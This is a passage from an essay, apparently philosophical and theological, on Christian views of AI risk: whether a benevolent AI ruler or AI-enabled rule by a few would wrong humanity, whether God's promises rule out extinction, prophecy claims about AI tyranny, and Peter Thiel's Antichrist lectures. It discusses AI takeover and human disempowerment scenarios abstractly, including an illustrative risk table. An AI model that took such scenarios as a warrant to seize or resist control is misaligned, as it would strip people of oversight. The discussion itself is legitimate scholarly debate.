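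His argument from human value is vulnerable to the last question because, like Aquinas, he locates God's image in the intellect. If intellect is what makes humans precious, a greater intellect might be more precious still. Aquinas thought that angels were, strictly speaking, more fully in God's image than humans are. But he did not conclude that God could do without humans, because he believed that the universe was better for containing many kinds of good thing. By the same reasoning, a Christian could accept that wise machines would improve the cosmos while denying that they could make up for the loss of humanity. This assumes that the machines would really understand something, which many Christians doubt.

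Dorobantu rejects the successionist picture on other grounds. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock see humanity's role as bringing about minds that will fill the universe with intelligence. Christians also expect a transformed creation, but for them its purpose is a relationship of love between God and humans. Dorobantu argues that without this relationship, filling the universe with information is empty and would end in heat death, the cold, motionless state that physicists describe. The heat death argument isn't very persuasive, since a universe run by humans might end the same way, and a successionist can value what happens before then. The argument about purpose raises a real disagreement, but only people who already believe that creation has such a purpose will find it decisive.

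### A few people in charge

When a few people rule everyone else through AI that does exactly what they tell it, humanity as a whole has not lost control to machines. Most people would still be as powerless as they were under the benevolent AI, but a definition of loss of control that concerns only the machines would not cover this case.

On a welfare account, we can't judge rule by a few people until we see how they behave. Bostrom and Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe if the regime were bad enough and could never end. Republicans can object immediately because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their tradition treats domination as the main political evil. Rule by a few is the oldest form of domination, though here the means of enforcement is new. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses another philosopher's ideal, which includes "having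 no other individual as master". Someone who held that ideal and thought that an AI was not an individual might find rule by a few people worse than rule by a machine.

The theological account supports an objection just as quickly, because Genesis gives dominion to humankind in general. In Ezekiel 34, God condemns the shepherds of Israel, meaning its leaders, for feeding themselves instead of the sheep, and says he will hold them responsible for the flock and take it away from them. A ruler whose AI police could put down any revolt would have no human to answer to, but on this account he would still answer to God. That adds a charge against the ruler that a republican cannot make, though it gives his subjects no new way to remove him.

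### Would a better ruler be a better image of God?

The theological objection to the benevolent ruler depends on humans having a special claim to rule, and Dorobantu's question about AI as a better steward puts that claim in doubt. If the functional interpretation is right and better rulers are better representatives of God, an AI that ruled better than humans would be a better image of God than we are.

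Some Christian accounts of the image are open to this challenge. Primeau (2026), in *Logos-Like Machines*, argues that humans show their likeness to God by using their intelligence and freedom to govern and cultivate the cosmos. He thinks AI's imitation of the human intellect is only superficially convincing, so AI presumably does not bear this likeness. But that defence will look weaker as machines become more capable, because it depends on what they lack.

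Dorobantu has two replies of his own. The first is that dominion involves more than good administration. He draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who holds that humans have a priestly calling to raise the whole world toward union with God by freely cooperating with him. An AI might manage fisheries perfectly without doing this. The second is that people resemble God in their relationships, which depend on their being vulnerable to one another. Christians believe that God himself became vulnerable and died on a cross, so humans are like him when they love and can be hurt, not when they are "mighty and unbreakable". A machine with backup copies on several computers is much less vulnerable than a person.

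These ideas are attractive, but they save the functional interpretation by locating much of the image outside ordinary ruling. They also rest partly on predictions about machines. Dorobantu expects AI to remain very unlike humans, but he warns theologians against declaring that no machine could ever become a self. If a machine did become a self, and it loved people and prayed, his replies would no longer clearly exclude it from the image.

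A stronger reply is that ruling better does not make anyone a better image of God. Dorobantu mentions that the functional interpretation places human distinctiveness in election, meaning God's choice of humans, rather than in their mental abilities. Similarly, the ambassador to France is whoever the government appointed, even if someone else speaks better French. Genesis supports this reading. God gave humans rule over the earth although he could have ruled it better himself, so competence cannot have been his only reason for choosing them.

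The story of Saul is a hard case for this reply, because it shows that God sometimes takes an office from a bad ruler and gives it to a better one. In 1 Samuel 15, God rejects Saul as king for disobeying him, and Samuel tells Saul that God has given the kingdom to a neighbour who is better than he is. That neighbour is David, who does not treat being better as permission to take over. He twice has the chance to kill Saul, in chapters 24 and 26, and both times refuses because Saul is still the king whom God anointed. On that model, however well an AI governed, it would acquire dominion only if God transferred it.

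The story also suggests that God could take the task of ruling away from humans, so their dignity is safe only if it does not depend entirely on keeping that task. Genesis 9:6 still treats humans as God's image just after the flood, when he has judged nearly all of them to be corrupt, so their failure as rulers evidently had not cancelled their worth. The most defensible version of the reply is therefore that God gave humans both a standing and a task. They can keep the standing even if they can no longer carry out the task, and perhaps even if they lose the task itself. This modifies the functional interpretation, since someone who says that the image is only the task cannot accept it.

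A summary of The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* (2026) asks whether intelligence can ever confer the dignity that Christianity finds in every person. According to the appointment reply, intelligence cannot confer that dignity, however capable the machine, and humans do not lose theirs by being less intelligent than a machine.

### If dignity is safe, how much has been lost?

If humans under a benevolent AI would keep their lives, comfort and dignity, the reply seems to leave the theological account with much less to object to. The Bible even includes advice for living under someone else's rule. In Jeremiah 29, the prophet writes to Israelites whom Nebuchadnezzar has deported to Babylon, telling them to build houses, plant gardens, marry and work for the good of the city.

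Losing what goes with a status can be worse for someone who still holds the status. Officials who turn a citizen away from a polling station wrong her because she is still a citizen, while a tourist they turn away loses nothing, because she had no right to vote there. In the same way, humans who kept their standing before God could object to being shut out of the work that belonged to it. Jeremiah's exiles could live decently in Babylon, yet he still promised that God would bring them home.

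How serious the complaint is depends on whether it matters who exercises dominion. Only the result matters when someone fixes a leaking pipe, but a father who sends a brilliant actor to play with his children is not being a better father. If God gave humans dominion only so that somebody would look after the animals and the soil, a machine that did it better would be good news. The theological account works only if dominion is more like fatherhood, something God wanted humans in particular to do and to grow through doing. God appointed humans when he could have managed without them, which is some evidence for this, but not enough to show that the loss would outweigh the end of war and disease. A Christian could reasonably accept a machine ruler that ended both as the lesser evil, while still regretting the loss.

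### Dominion as a licence to exploit

Another critic would say that human dominion deserves less defense than this. In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967), the historian Lynn White Jr. blamed Western Christianity for teaching people that nature exists to serve them. Aquinas gives this charge some support, since Riedener reports that he held that everything else on earth exists for humans, and that someone who kills another person's ox wrongs only the owner. Factory farming now kills tens of billions of animals a year, so the end of human rule might be the best thing that could happen to them.

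The usual answer is that dominion means stewardship. Riedener hopes that Christians will reject what Aquinas says about the ox and, drawing on the theologian Andrew Linzey, suggests that humans should use their power over animals as a "loving and respectful and liberal guard" would. Deuteronomy 25 supports this view by forbidding farmers to muzzle an ox while it treads the grain, so that it can eat as it works. But 1 Corinthians 9 gives some support to the other side, because Paul quotes that law, asks whether God is really concerned about oxen, and applies it to paying preachers.

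Stewardship is the better reading of dominion, but it makes human rule harder to defend. Humans could hardly be accused of failing at dominion if it were simply a right to use the earth, but on this reading it is a duty of care, which they have neglected on an enormous scale. An AI that closed the factory farms would be doing what God had asked humans to do. God's appointment would still give humans a claim to rule, but they would owe God an explanation for how they have ruled. They would defend that claim better by changing how they treat animals than by pointing out that God chose them.

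The objection may also apply to AI. *The Veto Variable* notes that if an AI were the kind of being that domination can wrong, a human right to overrule it at any time, for any reason, would clearly be domination. Genesis lists fish, birds and land animals under human rule, but not minds that humans might make. Stewards who took their duty of care seriously would have to ask whether it covered those minds too. They might need to keep the power to stop an AI while accepting limits on what else they could do to it.

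## Whether God's providence rules out an AI catastrophe

Some Christians accept that AI is dangerous but believe that God will never let it wipe out humanity. United Church of God's *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Mankind?*, an article from a small American denomination, accepts that people could annihilate themselves but says God "will not allow us to destroy ourselves completely". Joe Carter, a pastor who writes for The Gospel Coalition, used a similar belief around 2015 to dismiss work on AI risk. He wrote in Religion & Liberty Online's *How Eschatology Affects Effective Altruism* that Christianity and its followers "will be around to the end", and that Christians could keep helping people who needed them today while people in Silicon Valley worried about robots.

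Written out in full, the argument from providence runs as follows.

1. God has promised that human beings will be alive when Christ returns.
2. An AI catastrophe would break that promise.
3. God keeps his promises, so an AI catastrophe will not happen.
4. Nobody needs to prevent what will not happen.
5. So nobody needs to prevent an AI catastrophe.

A believer can accept the first three steps without the fourth. Joseph Mattera, in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), draws two conclusions from God's sovereignty. The first is that no company, government, scientist or machine has the moral authority to decide whether the human race continues, because the earth belongs to God and humans are only its stewards. The second is that God can again limit human destruction, as he did at Babel. Mattera grants that people can cause enormous devastation, as nuclear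 weapons show, but denies that they can overthrow God's purposes.

It can make sense to forbid something that God will not allow to happen. Like Riedener's speeding driver, a company that risked everyone's lives would be guilty even if God made sure that nobody got hurt, and other people would be right to stop it beforehand. Mattera's prohibition is therefore a reason for safety work, and his reassurance does not cancel that reason unless the fourth step is true.

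### What the texts promise

Defenders of the first premise can cite several texts, some much stronger than others. In Genesis 9:11, God promises never again to destroy all life with a flood. This promise covers only floods and only what God himself will do, so it doesn't rule out humans causing a different kind of disaster.

In Matthew 16:18, Jesus says that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. If a church needs living members on earth, this promise implies that some humans will survive. But Hades is the realm of the dead, so Jesus may mean that death will not keep the church's members, and God could fulfill that promise by raising them from the dead.

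Matthew 24:22 is more relevant because Jesus describes days so terrible that nobody would survive them if God did not cut them short for the sake of his chosen people. Mattera draws a general principle about limits on destruction from the verse, but acknowledges a dispute over whether the passage concerns the fall of Jerusalem or the end of the age. On either reading, Jesus expects the rescue to come only after great suffering. Six verses earlier, he tells people in Judea to flee to the mountains, which suggests that God's protection does not make precautions pointless.

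The strongest support comes from the creeds, the statements of belief that many Christians recite in church. In the Apostles' Creed and the Nicene Creed, Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. Augustine allowed that "the living" might mean the righteous, but that reading is harder to apply to 1 Thessalonians 4, where Paul expects that some believers will still be alive to meet Christ when he comes.

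Riedener thinks that such reasoning should not give anyone much confidence. He considers the thought that Jesus would have redeemed humanity in vain if God let it burn up two thousand years later, and replies that God has already allowed great misery, so he might allow extinction too. This is a good answer to the vague idea that a loving God would never permit extinction, but a weaker one to someone who relies on a specific promise from God, because past misery did not break that promise.

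Riedener also points out that the Bible has many more grim scenes of the end than promises of a boundless future, and he takes these scenes as a sign that humans might exterminate themselves. In Revelation 20, for example, the nations gather for war shortly before earth and heaven vanish. But before they vanish, fire from heaven consumes the nations' armies as they besiege God's people. The scene shows that God may allow a terrible war, but it doesn't show that humans will kill everyone.

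A better warning comes from Jeremiah 7, where the people of Jerusalem feel safe because God's temple stands in their city. They had some basis for this, since in 1 Kings 9 God told Solomon that he had put his name there for ever. But he also said he would reject the temple if Israel turned away from him. Jeremiah tells the people that they are trusting in deceptive words, and the Babylonians later burn the temple down. People who rightly believe that God keeps his promises can still misunderstand what he promised.

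### The 2022 exchange on the EA Forum

In the autumn of 2022, a Catholic priest challenged the first premise in *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, a post on the EA Forum. The forum is a website for effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The priest had a background in electronic engineering and was studying for a doctorate in theology at Durham University. His post introduced his essay *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, which he had written for a Catholic publication.

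The priest argued that the Church formed its doctrines when nobody could imagine humans wiping themselves out. He said the atomic bomb changed that, and that believers should stop presuming humanity will last until some appointed end. He appealed to the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman, who held that Church teaching can develop in response to new knowledge as long as its principles remain continuous.

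He argued first that the date of the end is not fixed. He followed the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and his colleagues, who found that many early Christian writers believed prayer and repentance could hasten or delay it. Justin Martyr thought God was putting off the world's destruction because of the Christians in it, and Tertullian prayed for the end to come later.

He also argued that humanity can fail: one person can waste the vocation God gave her, and by analogy a whole species could too. If the end depends on people doing God's will, believers have no grounds to treat it as "history's safety net" that will catch them after a disaster they cause.

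The priest's claim about timing does not settle whether God would let humanity die out. God could be patient about the date and still refuse to let humanity die first, just as a father who waits for his children to finish swimming will still go in after them if they start to drown. The priest also suggested that God's promise to give Abraham as many descendants as the stars might be literally true. One sympathetic commenter calculated that this would mean 300 billion trillion people, far more than the earth could support. But if God has promised that all those people will be born, humanity cannot die out before then, so the example counts against the priest's argument.

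A former Catholic, now an atheist, replied that Christianity could not absorb the idea of human extinction and remain Christian. The writer cited the creeds, Paul and Matthew 16:18, and concluded that when Christ returns there must be living humans for him to judge and a church for him to find. Christ's return is central to the faith, so changing this belief would break the continuity that Newman required. The writer was arguing that serious concern about extinction comes from a secular view of the world and that Christians could not simply borrow it, and did not mean the argument as reassurance.

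A third writer thought both sides were worrying too much about certainty, and argued that being sure you will prevent a catastrophe "does not excuse you from working hard to do it". While typing the comment, the writer was certain of finishing it, but still had to type it. Prophecies can likewise come true through what people do.

The former Catholic answered that no Christian, not even a Calvinist, thinks that God's government of the world excludes human action. How the two fit together is the difficult question. Christianity teaches that God is always at work in the world, so a prophecy that humans will survive is partly about what God will do. If everyone died before Christ returned, God too would have acted differently than he said he would.

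The priest replied that deeply religious people still look both ways before they cross the street. Theologians have long tried to explain how a person can fail despite God's hopes for her, and he was optimistic that their explanations could extend to the species. The former Catholic objected that theologians are explaining how something revealed could be true, since scripture says that some people will not be saved. Scripture also says that Christ will return to judge the living, so to extend those explanations to the species, the priest would have to explain how a revelation could turn out false. Judas's betrayal is a closer case, because Jesus foretold it and theologians still ask whether Judas was free to refuse, but the former Catholic thought that this was different too.

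The former Catholic has the better reading of the creeds. The priest could respond that the promise is conditional, citing Jeremiah 18, where God says he may withdraw the good he intended for a nation if it does evil. But very few Christians recite the creed as though Christ's return to the living were conditional. The third writer's point is more important in practice, because it shows that the fourth step fails even if the first three are true.

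### If you are going to recover, why call a doctor?

The fourth step resembles an ancient puzzle called the lazy argument. Cicero gives the standard version in *On Fate*. Suppose you are ill, and you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever outcome is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this argument would have no reason to do anything.

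Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple events, which will happen whatever anyone does, from events that fate joins to others. If Laius is going to have a son, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he needs an opponent. In the same way, fate may have settled both that you will recover and that you will call the doctor who cures you.

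Paul's shipwreck in Acts 27 is a Christian example. During a storm, an angel tells Paul that everyone on board will live, and he tells the crew. When some of the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and all 276 people reach land. Paul fully believed the promise, but he also believed that its fulfilment depended on the sailors staying aboard.

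So the fourth step works only if human survival is a simple event in Chrysippus's sense, one that God will bring about whatever people do. None of the texts settles whether it is. God might protect humanity through safety research and treaties, or by letting a war destroy the data centres, which nobody should want to rely on. In the book of Esther, the Jews of Persia face a massacre, and Mordecai asks his cousin Esther to plead with the king. He tells her that if she keeps silent, help will come from somewhere else, but she and her father's family will die. Mordecai is sure that his people will survive, but he still thinks Esther's choice matters a great deal.

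Chrysippus's answer shows that calling the doctor makes a difference, but not that you are free to call him. Cicero reports that Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, rejected the answer and argued that if everything is fated, nothing is in our power. A Christian who believes that God determines every human choice has the same difficulty. But it applies to every choice, including whether to buy groceries, so it gives nobody a special reason to neglect the risk from AI.

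Riedener makes a similar point about road accidents. If every accident accords with God's will, Christians might feel a kind of serenity and trust that their care will be rewarded, but they still ought to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. He distinguishes this hope from optimism that no accident will happen. The WORLD opinion piece *Building hope in the age of AI* bases its hope on the belief that God is the author of history, and recommends treating AI as a matter of stewardship. This is hope in Riedener's sense, because people still have to act.

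A defender of the argument could object to the comparison because God has promised human survival but has not promised anyone a safe drive. In Matthew 4, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the temple and tells him to throw himself down, quoting the promise in Psalm 91 that angels will catch him. Jesus doesn't dispute the promise, but he refuses to jump because people should not put God to the test. Even if God has guaranteed human survival, a company that took reckless risks because of that guarantee would be putting God to the test in the same way.

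The better version of Carter's argument is that money and time are limited, so if God will ensure humanity's survival, Christians might do more good by helping people whom nobody has promised to rescue. Riedener replies that avoiding extinction is closer to the duty not to kill than to charity, so people cannot make up for neglecting it by giving generously to the poor. This seems right for the companies that create the danger and the governments that permit it, but it is less convincing for a churchgoer who has $50 to give away and is not building AI. She may reasonably choose famine relief, though she could make the same choice without any view about providence. Surveys are needed to find out how many believers become less willing to act because they trust God with the outcome.

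### Roser and Riedener on letting go

Dominic Roser's *Control or surrender* describes a subtler way faith might reduce people's efforts. Effective altruists tend to think that if humans do not take responsibility for the world, nobody will. Christianity also asks people to let go. In Judges 7, God tells Gideon to fight with 300 of the 32,000 men available. Jesus tells his followers not to worry about tomorrow, and compares the kingdom of God to seed that grows while the farmer sleeps. Roser suggests that God has a better overview than humans do, and that holding back teaches people trust and humility.

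Roser does not recommend passivity, since Christianity also values planning and initiative. People might act as if everything depended on them while trusting God inwardly, but he thinks this only reduces the tension between planning and trust, because real trust in God must have some effect on what people do. He also doubts that most people who avoid deliberate planning are trusting God instead, since usually they are just carrying on without much thought.

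Riedener is not sure that Roser means to disagree with him, but he objects to one reading of Roser's idea, on which trust in God somewhat reduces the need for caution. He thinks it would be strange for Christians to check their brakes half as often as atheists. He argues that God's existence should either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it altogether, and that a position in between is unstable. Even if Roser is right, Riedener adds, such limited trust would not undermine the practical case for reducing extinction risk.

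The Sabbath suggests a middle position. Israelites had to stop work one day in seven, even during the harvest, and trust that they would still have enough to eat. This was a real but partial surrender of control. In Luke 14, Jesus assumes that anyone whose child or ox fell into a well on the Sabbath would pull it out at once. People gave up some of their own gain while still caring for others in danger. If Roser's idea works the same way, it gives Christians no reason to be less careful about AI.

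It may even give them a reason to slow down. A company that builds dangerous AI because it trusts nobody else to build it first is refusing to give up control. Gideon gave up most of his army before a battle, which is a much greater risk than giving up a few months' lead. Surrendering control to God is different from surrendering it to a machine, and Roser's examples concern only surrender to God.

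### Surviving without ruling

Even a reader who accepts every text at face value has reason to question the second premise. The promise that people will be alive when Christ returns would fail only if every human died. If AI killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people, about 800,000 would be left, which is more than enough to fulfill it. God saved only eight people in the flood. The promise also covers human survival, not human rule. Similarly, in Acts 27, Paul tells the crew that they will all survive but lose the ship.

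The Bible describes long periods in which God's people survived under someone else's rule. In Genesis 15, God promises Abraham countless descendants, and a few verses later tells him that they will be slaves in a foreign country for four hundred years. Exodus 1 describes them in Egypt as fruitful, multiplying and filling the land. This repeats the language of Genesis 1:28 but leaves out dominion, which Pharaoh holds.

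Jeremiah told the exiles in Babylon that God would bring them home after seventy years. God kept this promise when the Persians let them return, but they did not regain their independence. In Nehemiah 9, the people complain to God that they are slaves in their own land, and that foreign kings rule over their bodies and their cattle as they please.

In these cases one nation fell under the rule of others, so humans were still ruling. But the New Testament applies a similar thought to humanity as a whole. Hebrews 2 quotes Psalm 8 on human rule and adds that we do not yet see everything under human control. On this view, human rule can be incomplete for a very long time without God's purpose having failed.

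A defender could reply that God ended the slavery in Egypt and the exile in Babylon, and that he will also end any rule by AI when Christ returns. If so, the loss would not be permanent, and strictly speaking it would not be an existential catastrophe. This is a real difference from the secular accounts, in which nobody comes to the rescue. But Christians do not know when Christ will return, and four hundred years is about sixteen generations. People who lived and died under AI rule would have no more control over their lives for knowing that it would end someday. (Some readers of prophecy draw the opposite conclusion from the end times, that a period of AI rule is bound to come.)

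Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, and a separate 15% chance that humans survive but lose their power with no means of their own to regain it. Suppose also that a Christian is 90% confident that God has promised to prevent extinction. The promise would reduce the risk of extinction to zero, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that it isn't real and the risk is still 5%. Her overall estimate of the risk of extinction is therefore 10% of 5%, or 0.5%.

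| Outcome | Without the promise | 90% confidence in the promise | Complete confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Disempowerment without extinction | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 15.5% | 15% |

In the table, things turn out well whenever God prevents extinction, so the 4.5 percentage points removed from the first row are not added to the second. This assumption favors the argument, because God could also keep his promise by letting people survive under an AI they could not remove. If all of the prevented risk moved to disempowerment, the second row would rise to 19.5% and the total would still be 20%.

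The promise matters more to someone who thinks extinction is much worse than disempowerment. If she counts it as ten times as bad, the weighted risk falls from 65 (5 × 10 + 15) to 20 (0.5 × 10 + 15), a drop of more than two-thirds. She could reasonably worry less than her secular neighbours do. But the 0.5% is not a reason for her to stop work, because God may intend to keep his promise through that work. Similarly, few patients die of infection after routine surgery partly because surgeons wash their hands, so the low death rate is not a reason for surgeons to stop washing them.

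Complete confidence in the promise would change what she works on more than how much she works. She could leave extinction to God, but the 15% would remain, and no text cited for the promise covers it. It would then make sense for her to work on the less dramatic dangers, such as a benefits office that has stopped training caseworkers or a government that no longer needs its citizens.

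## Whether AI rule is foretold or unavoidable

Some Christians read the Bible as promising that humanity will survive AI, while others read it as predicting that AI will rule. People who expect AI rule tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that scripture foretells a final tyranny and AI is part of it, that pride always ends in a fall, and that technical progress makes superintelligence unavoidable. Many nonreligious people believe the third claim.

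### A tyranny foretold in scripture

In Revelation 13, a beast rules every tribe and nation for forty-two months. A second beast has people make an image of the first, gives the image breath so that it can speak, and has anyone who refuses to worship it killed. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. This reminds preachers of AI, which can talk and could help a government shut people out of digital payments. They usually call the ruler the Antichrist, though that word appears only in the letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come.

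The Baptist pastor Joseph Hutchinson gave his warning about AI in a sermon on the end times. Endtime Ministries' *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks* presents a warning by the mathematician John Lennox as prophecy news. But Lennox warned that AI could become a tool of totalitarian control if left unchecked, which is not a prediction that it will.

A preacher who claims that scripture foretells AI rule would first have to show that Revelation 13 is about the distant future. Many scholars think it attacks the Roman Empire, partly because the letters of Nero's name in Hebrew add up to 666, the number of the beast. The preacher would then have to show that AI fits the passage better than earlier candidates did. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* notes that Americans have been naming the Antichrist since the country's founding,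 and have usually picked a political enemy. RealClearReligion's *The Antichrist Goes Mainstream* (2026) lists Barack Obama and Donald Trump among recent candidates.

Current events are equally easy to fit to prophecy. CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (November 2026) presented a series of technology outages alongside a Christian author's warning against depending too much on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked. An interpretation would be better evidence if somebody had published it before the events and a different outcome would have proved it wrong.

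According to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), Michael Bird asked N.T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm. Wright called the Antichrist's identity "a very American question" and connected it with dispensationalism, which divides history into distinct periods and usually expects a time of terrible suffering before Christ's visible return. Wright may be right about where dispensationalism is common, but that doesn't show it is false.

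Even if Revelation's prophecy is about the future, nobody knows whether it is about this technology or this century. Some British preachers mistook Napoleon for the Antichrist. If the final tyranny is certain, people cannot prevent it, but they can still refuse to help it. Revelation 14 warns them not to accept the beast's mark, which would make little sense if they had no choice. An engineer who thought a surveillance system might serve the beast would therefore have a strong reason not to build it.

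### Does pride always end in a fall?

Proverbs 16:18 says that pride goes before disaster. In *AI takeover* (Evangelicals Now, September 2026), the Baptist minister Mike Jackson compares AI with the overreach at Babel. The astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson says people since Babel have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security outside God. But neither minister says disaster is certain, and Wilkinson concludes only that "we need to tread carefully".

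Testing the proverb as a law would require identifying proud projects before their outcomes were known, then counting the failures. People more often infer the pride from the failure. The law is also hard to disprove because it has no deadline for the failure. The Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, gives the example of Solomon, whose success seduced him and whose empire God brought down. In 1 Kings 11, though, God delays the collapse until after Solomon's death.

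The Bible also tells of King Hezekiah, who grows proud but then humbles himself along with the people of Jerusalem, so God's anger does not reach them in his lifetime (2 Chronicles 32). On that model, a warning about pride is a reason to change course. The proverb also does not specify who will fall or how far. A proud AI company might go bankrupt, which would leave humans in charge.

### Superintelligence as the end of progress

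The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long argued that technology improves at an accelerating rate and will produce machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei makes the weaker claim that stopping AI development is infeasible. Rapid progress is good evidence that superintelligence is possible, and competition between companies and states makes it more likely. Anyone arguing that superintelligence is unavoidable would also have to show that no law, treaty or disaster could stop it.

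People have held back from some things they could probably do. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because human cloning offers much less money and military power. Wright compares fear of AI with the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s, and points out that the great powers agreed to prevent such a war. But they had already built the weapons, so his example gives more reason to hope that people can control a dangerous technology than that they will choose not to build it.

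Evangelicals Now reports that 70 British MPs and peers want an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. In a statement quoted in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology*, religious believers welcome powerful AI tools but oppose autonomous machines smarter than humans "that nobody knows how to control". These campaigns could fail, but their supporters clearly don't think the outcome is settled.

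Even if superintelligence is bound to arrive, AI won't necessarily rule. People could still affect when it arrives, who builds it and whether it is safe. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help make it so, by keeping companies racing to build it.

David Watts, a biophysicist, told Evangelicals Now that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is a "myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Watts argues that superintelligence could completely replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, whereas humans lived without it for millennia. He also thinks rival groups of superintelligent robots would probably destroy each other.

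Watts is right that superintelligence is not inevitable, but his diagnosis is doubtful, since a materialist can expect governments to ban superintelligence and a Christian who believes in souls can expect a soulless machine to outperform people. His other arguments are also weaker than they look. The world supported about a billion people before electricity and supports more than eight billion now, so many might not survive losing it. A war between superintelligent machines could kill the people caught in it, and an AI could take control of governments without replacing everyone with robots.

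### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, uses the same prophecies to argue against restraining AI. In autumn 2025, he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which is based on recordings, he described a twenty-first-century Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" but did not say who the Antichrist is. He called the climate activist Greta Thunberg, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because he thinks they want a world government to stop science.

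Thiel explained his reasoning in an interview with the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. In Vladimir Solovyov's story about the Antichrist, published in 1900, a charismatic humanitarian takes over the world, but Thiel thinks Solovyov never properly explains how. Thiel's own explanation is fear, because people have known since 1945 that technology might destroy the world, and they may accept almost any ruler who promises to prevent it. He argues that this ruler would have to watch every keystroke everywhere to stop dangerous AI. A world state with that much power would have no rival to check it, and people would have nowhere to escape to.

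He grants that AI is dangerous and that people should worry about both catastrophe and tyranny. He would put tyranny first because so few people worry about it. He also thinks that a society without growth would become nasty and authoritarian as people fought over what there was.

Thiel's biblical evidence is thin. He cites 1 Thessalonians 5:3 for the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", but Paul does not mention an Antichrist in that verse. He attributes the words to people in general, just before disaster strikes. The phrase would fit a company promising that its AI is safe equally well. Thiel also cites Matthew 24:6 to show that the Antichrist will rise by talking constantly about Armageddon, but in that verse Jesus tells his followers not to be alarmed by wars and rumours of wars.

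The political argument depends on whether restraining AI requires a world state. International inspectors check nuclear sites in most countries without governing any of them. Training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than a programmer with a laptop. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, which is much less than a world government. But he also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which supports Thiel's point about force. If training became cheap enough to do anywhere, Thiel's fear of constant surveillance would be more realistic.

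Thiel is not a fatalist. In 2 Thessalonians 2, something Paul calls the *katechon*, or restrainer, holds back a lawless figure whom Christians usually identify with the Antichrist. Thiel thinks the United States is a natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist. According to Reason, he ended the lectures by telling the audience they had choices to make.

He took the lectures to Rome in March 2026 and to Nashville that autumn. In Nashville he presented AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). In June, the National Catholic Reporter says, he had accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently acting as a Chinese communist agent, because Leo's call for regulation might slow only the American side of the AI race.

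Farrow objects that the Bible does not present "Antichrist or Armageddon" as a choice. Thiel wants Christians to escape both, but in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and is defeated there. Farrow adds that technology can neither summon nor restrain the Antichrist, and asks why Thiel and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, show no interest in Jesus. These are serious objections to Thiel's theology, but someone who knows nothing about the Bible could still share his fear of a world state.

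Other critics look at who benefits from the argument. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, quotes the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire*, which complained that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, argues in a Baptist publication that Thiel fits the description himself, because he has extreme wealth, influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Calling Thiel the Antichrist repeats Thiel's mistake, but Smiley's point about surveillance is fair, because someone who fears a state that can watch everyone should also worry about the companies that sell it the tools.

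Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, argues that Thiel's theory shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith if its supporters are the Antichrist's troops. Lichtenberg also recounts the end of Solovyov's story, which does not involve the Antichrist's views on regulating technology. The Antichrist wins over most of the churches by offering each what it has always wanted, but then an old man asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer.

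Endtime Ministries and Thiel both expect a tyranny that watches everyone. Endtime Ministries fears that AI will make it possible, while Thiel fears that people will build it to control AI. Christians cannot settle which is more likely from Revelation, because the answer depends on how AI develops and on whether regulators answer to anyone. They have to judge both on the same evidence as everyone else.

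### AI risk as apocalyptic religion

Some critics say that secular warnings about AI are themselves a kind of end-times religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci made an influential comparison of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books about robotics and AI. The apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world and expected God to end history, make a new world and give his people glorified bodies. Geraci found similar hopes in the popular books, whose authors expected people to upload their minds into machines and live in perfect virtual bodies. These authors could not appeal to God, so they relied on evolution to guarantee the new world.

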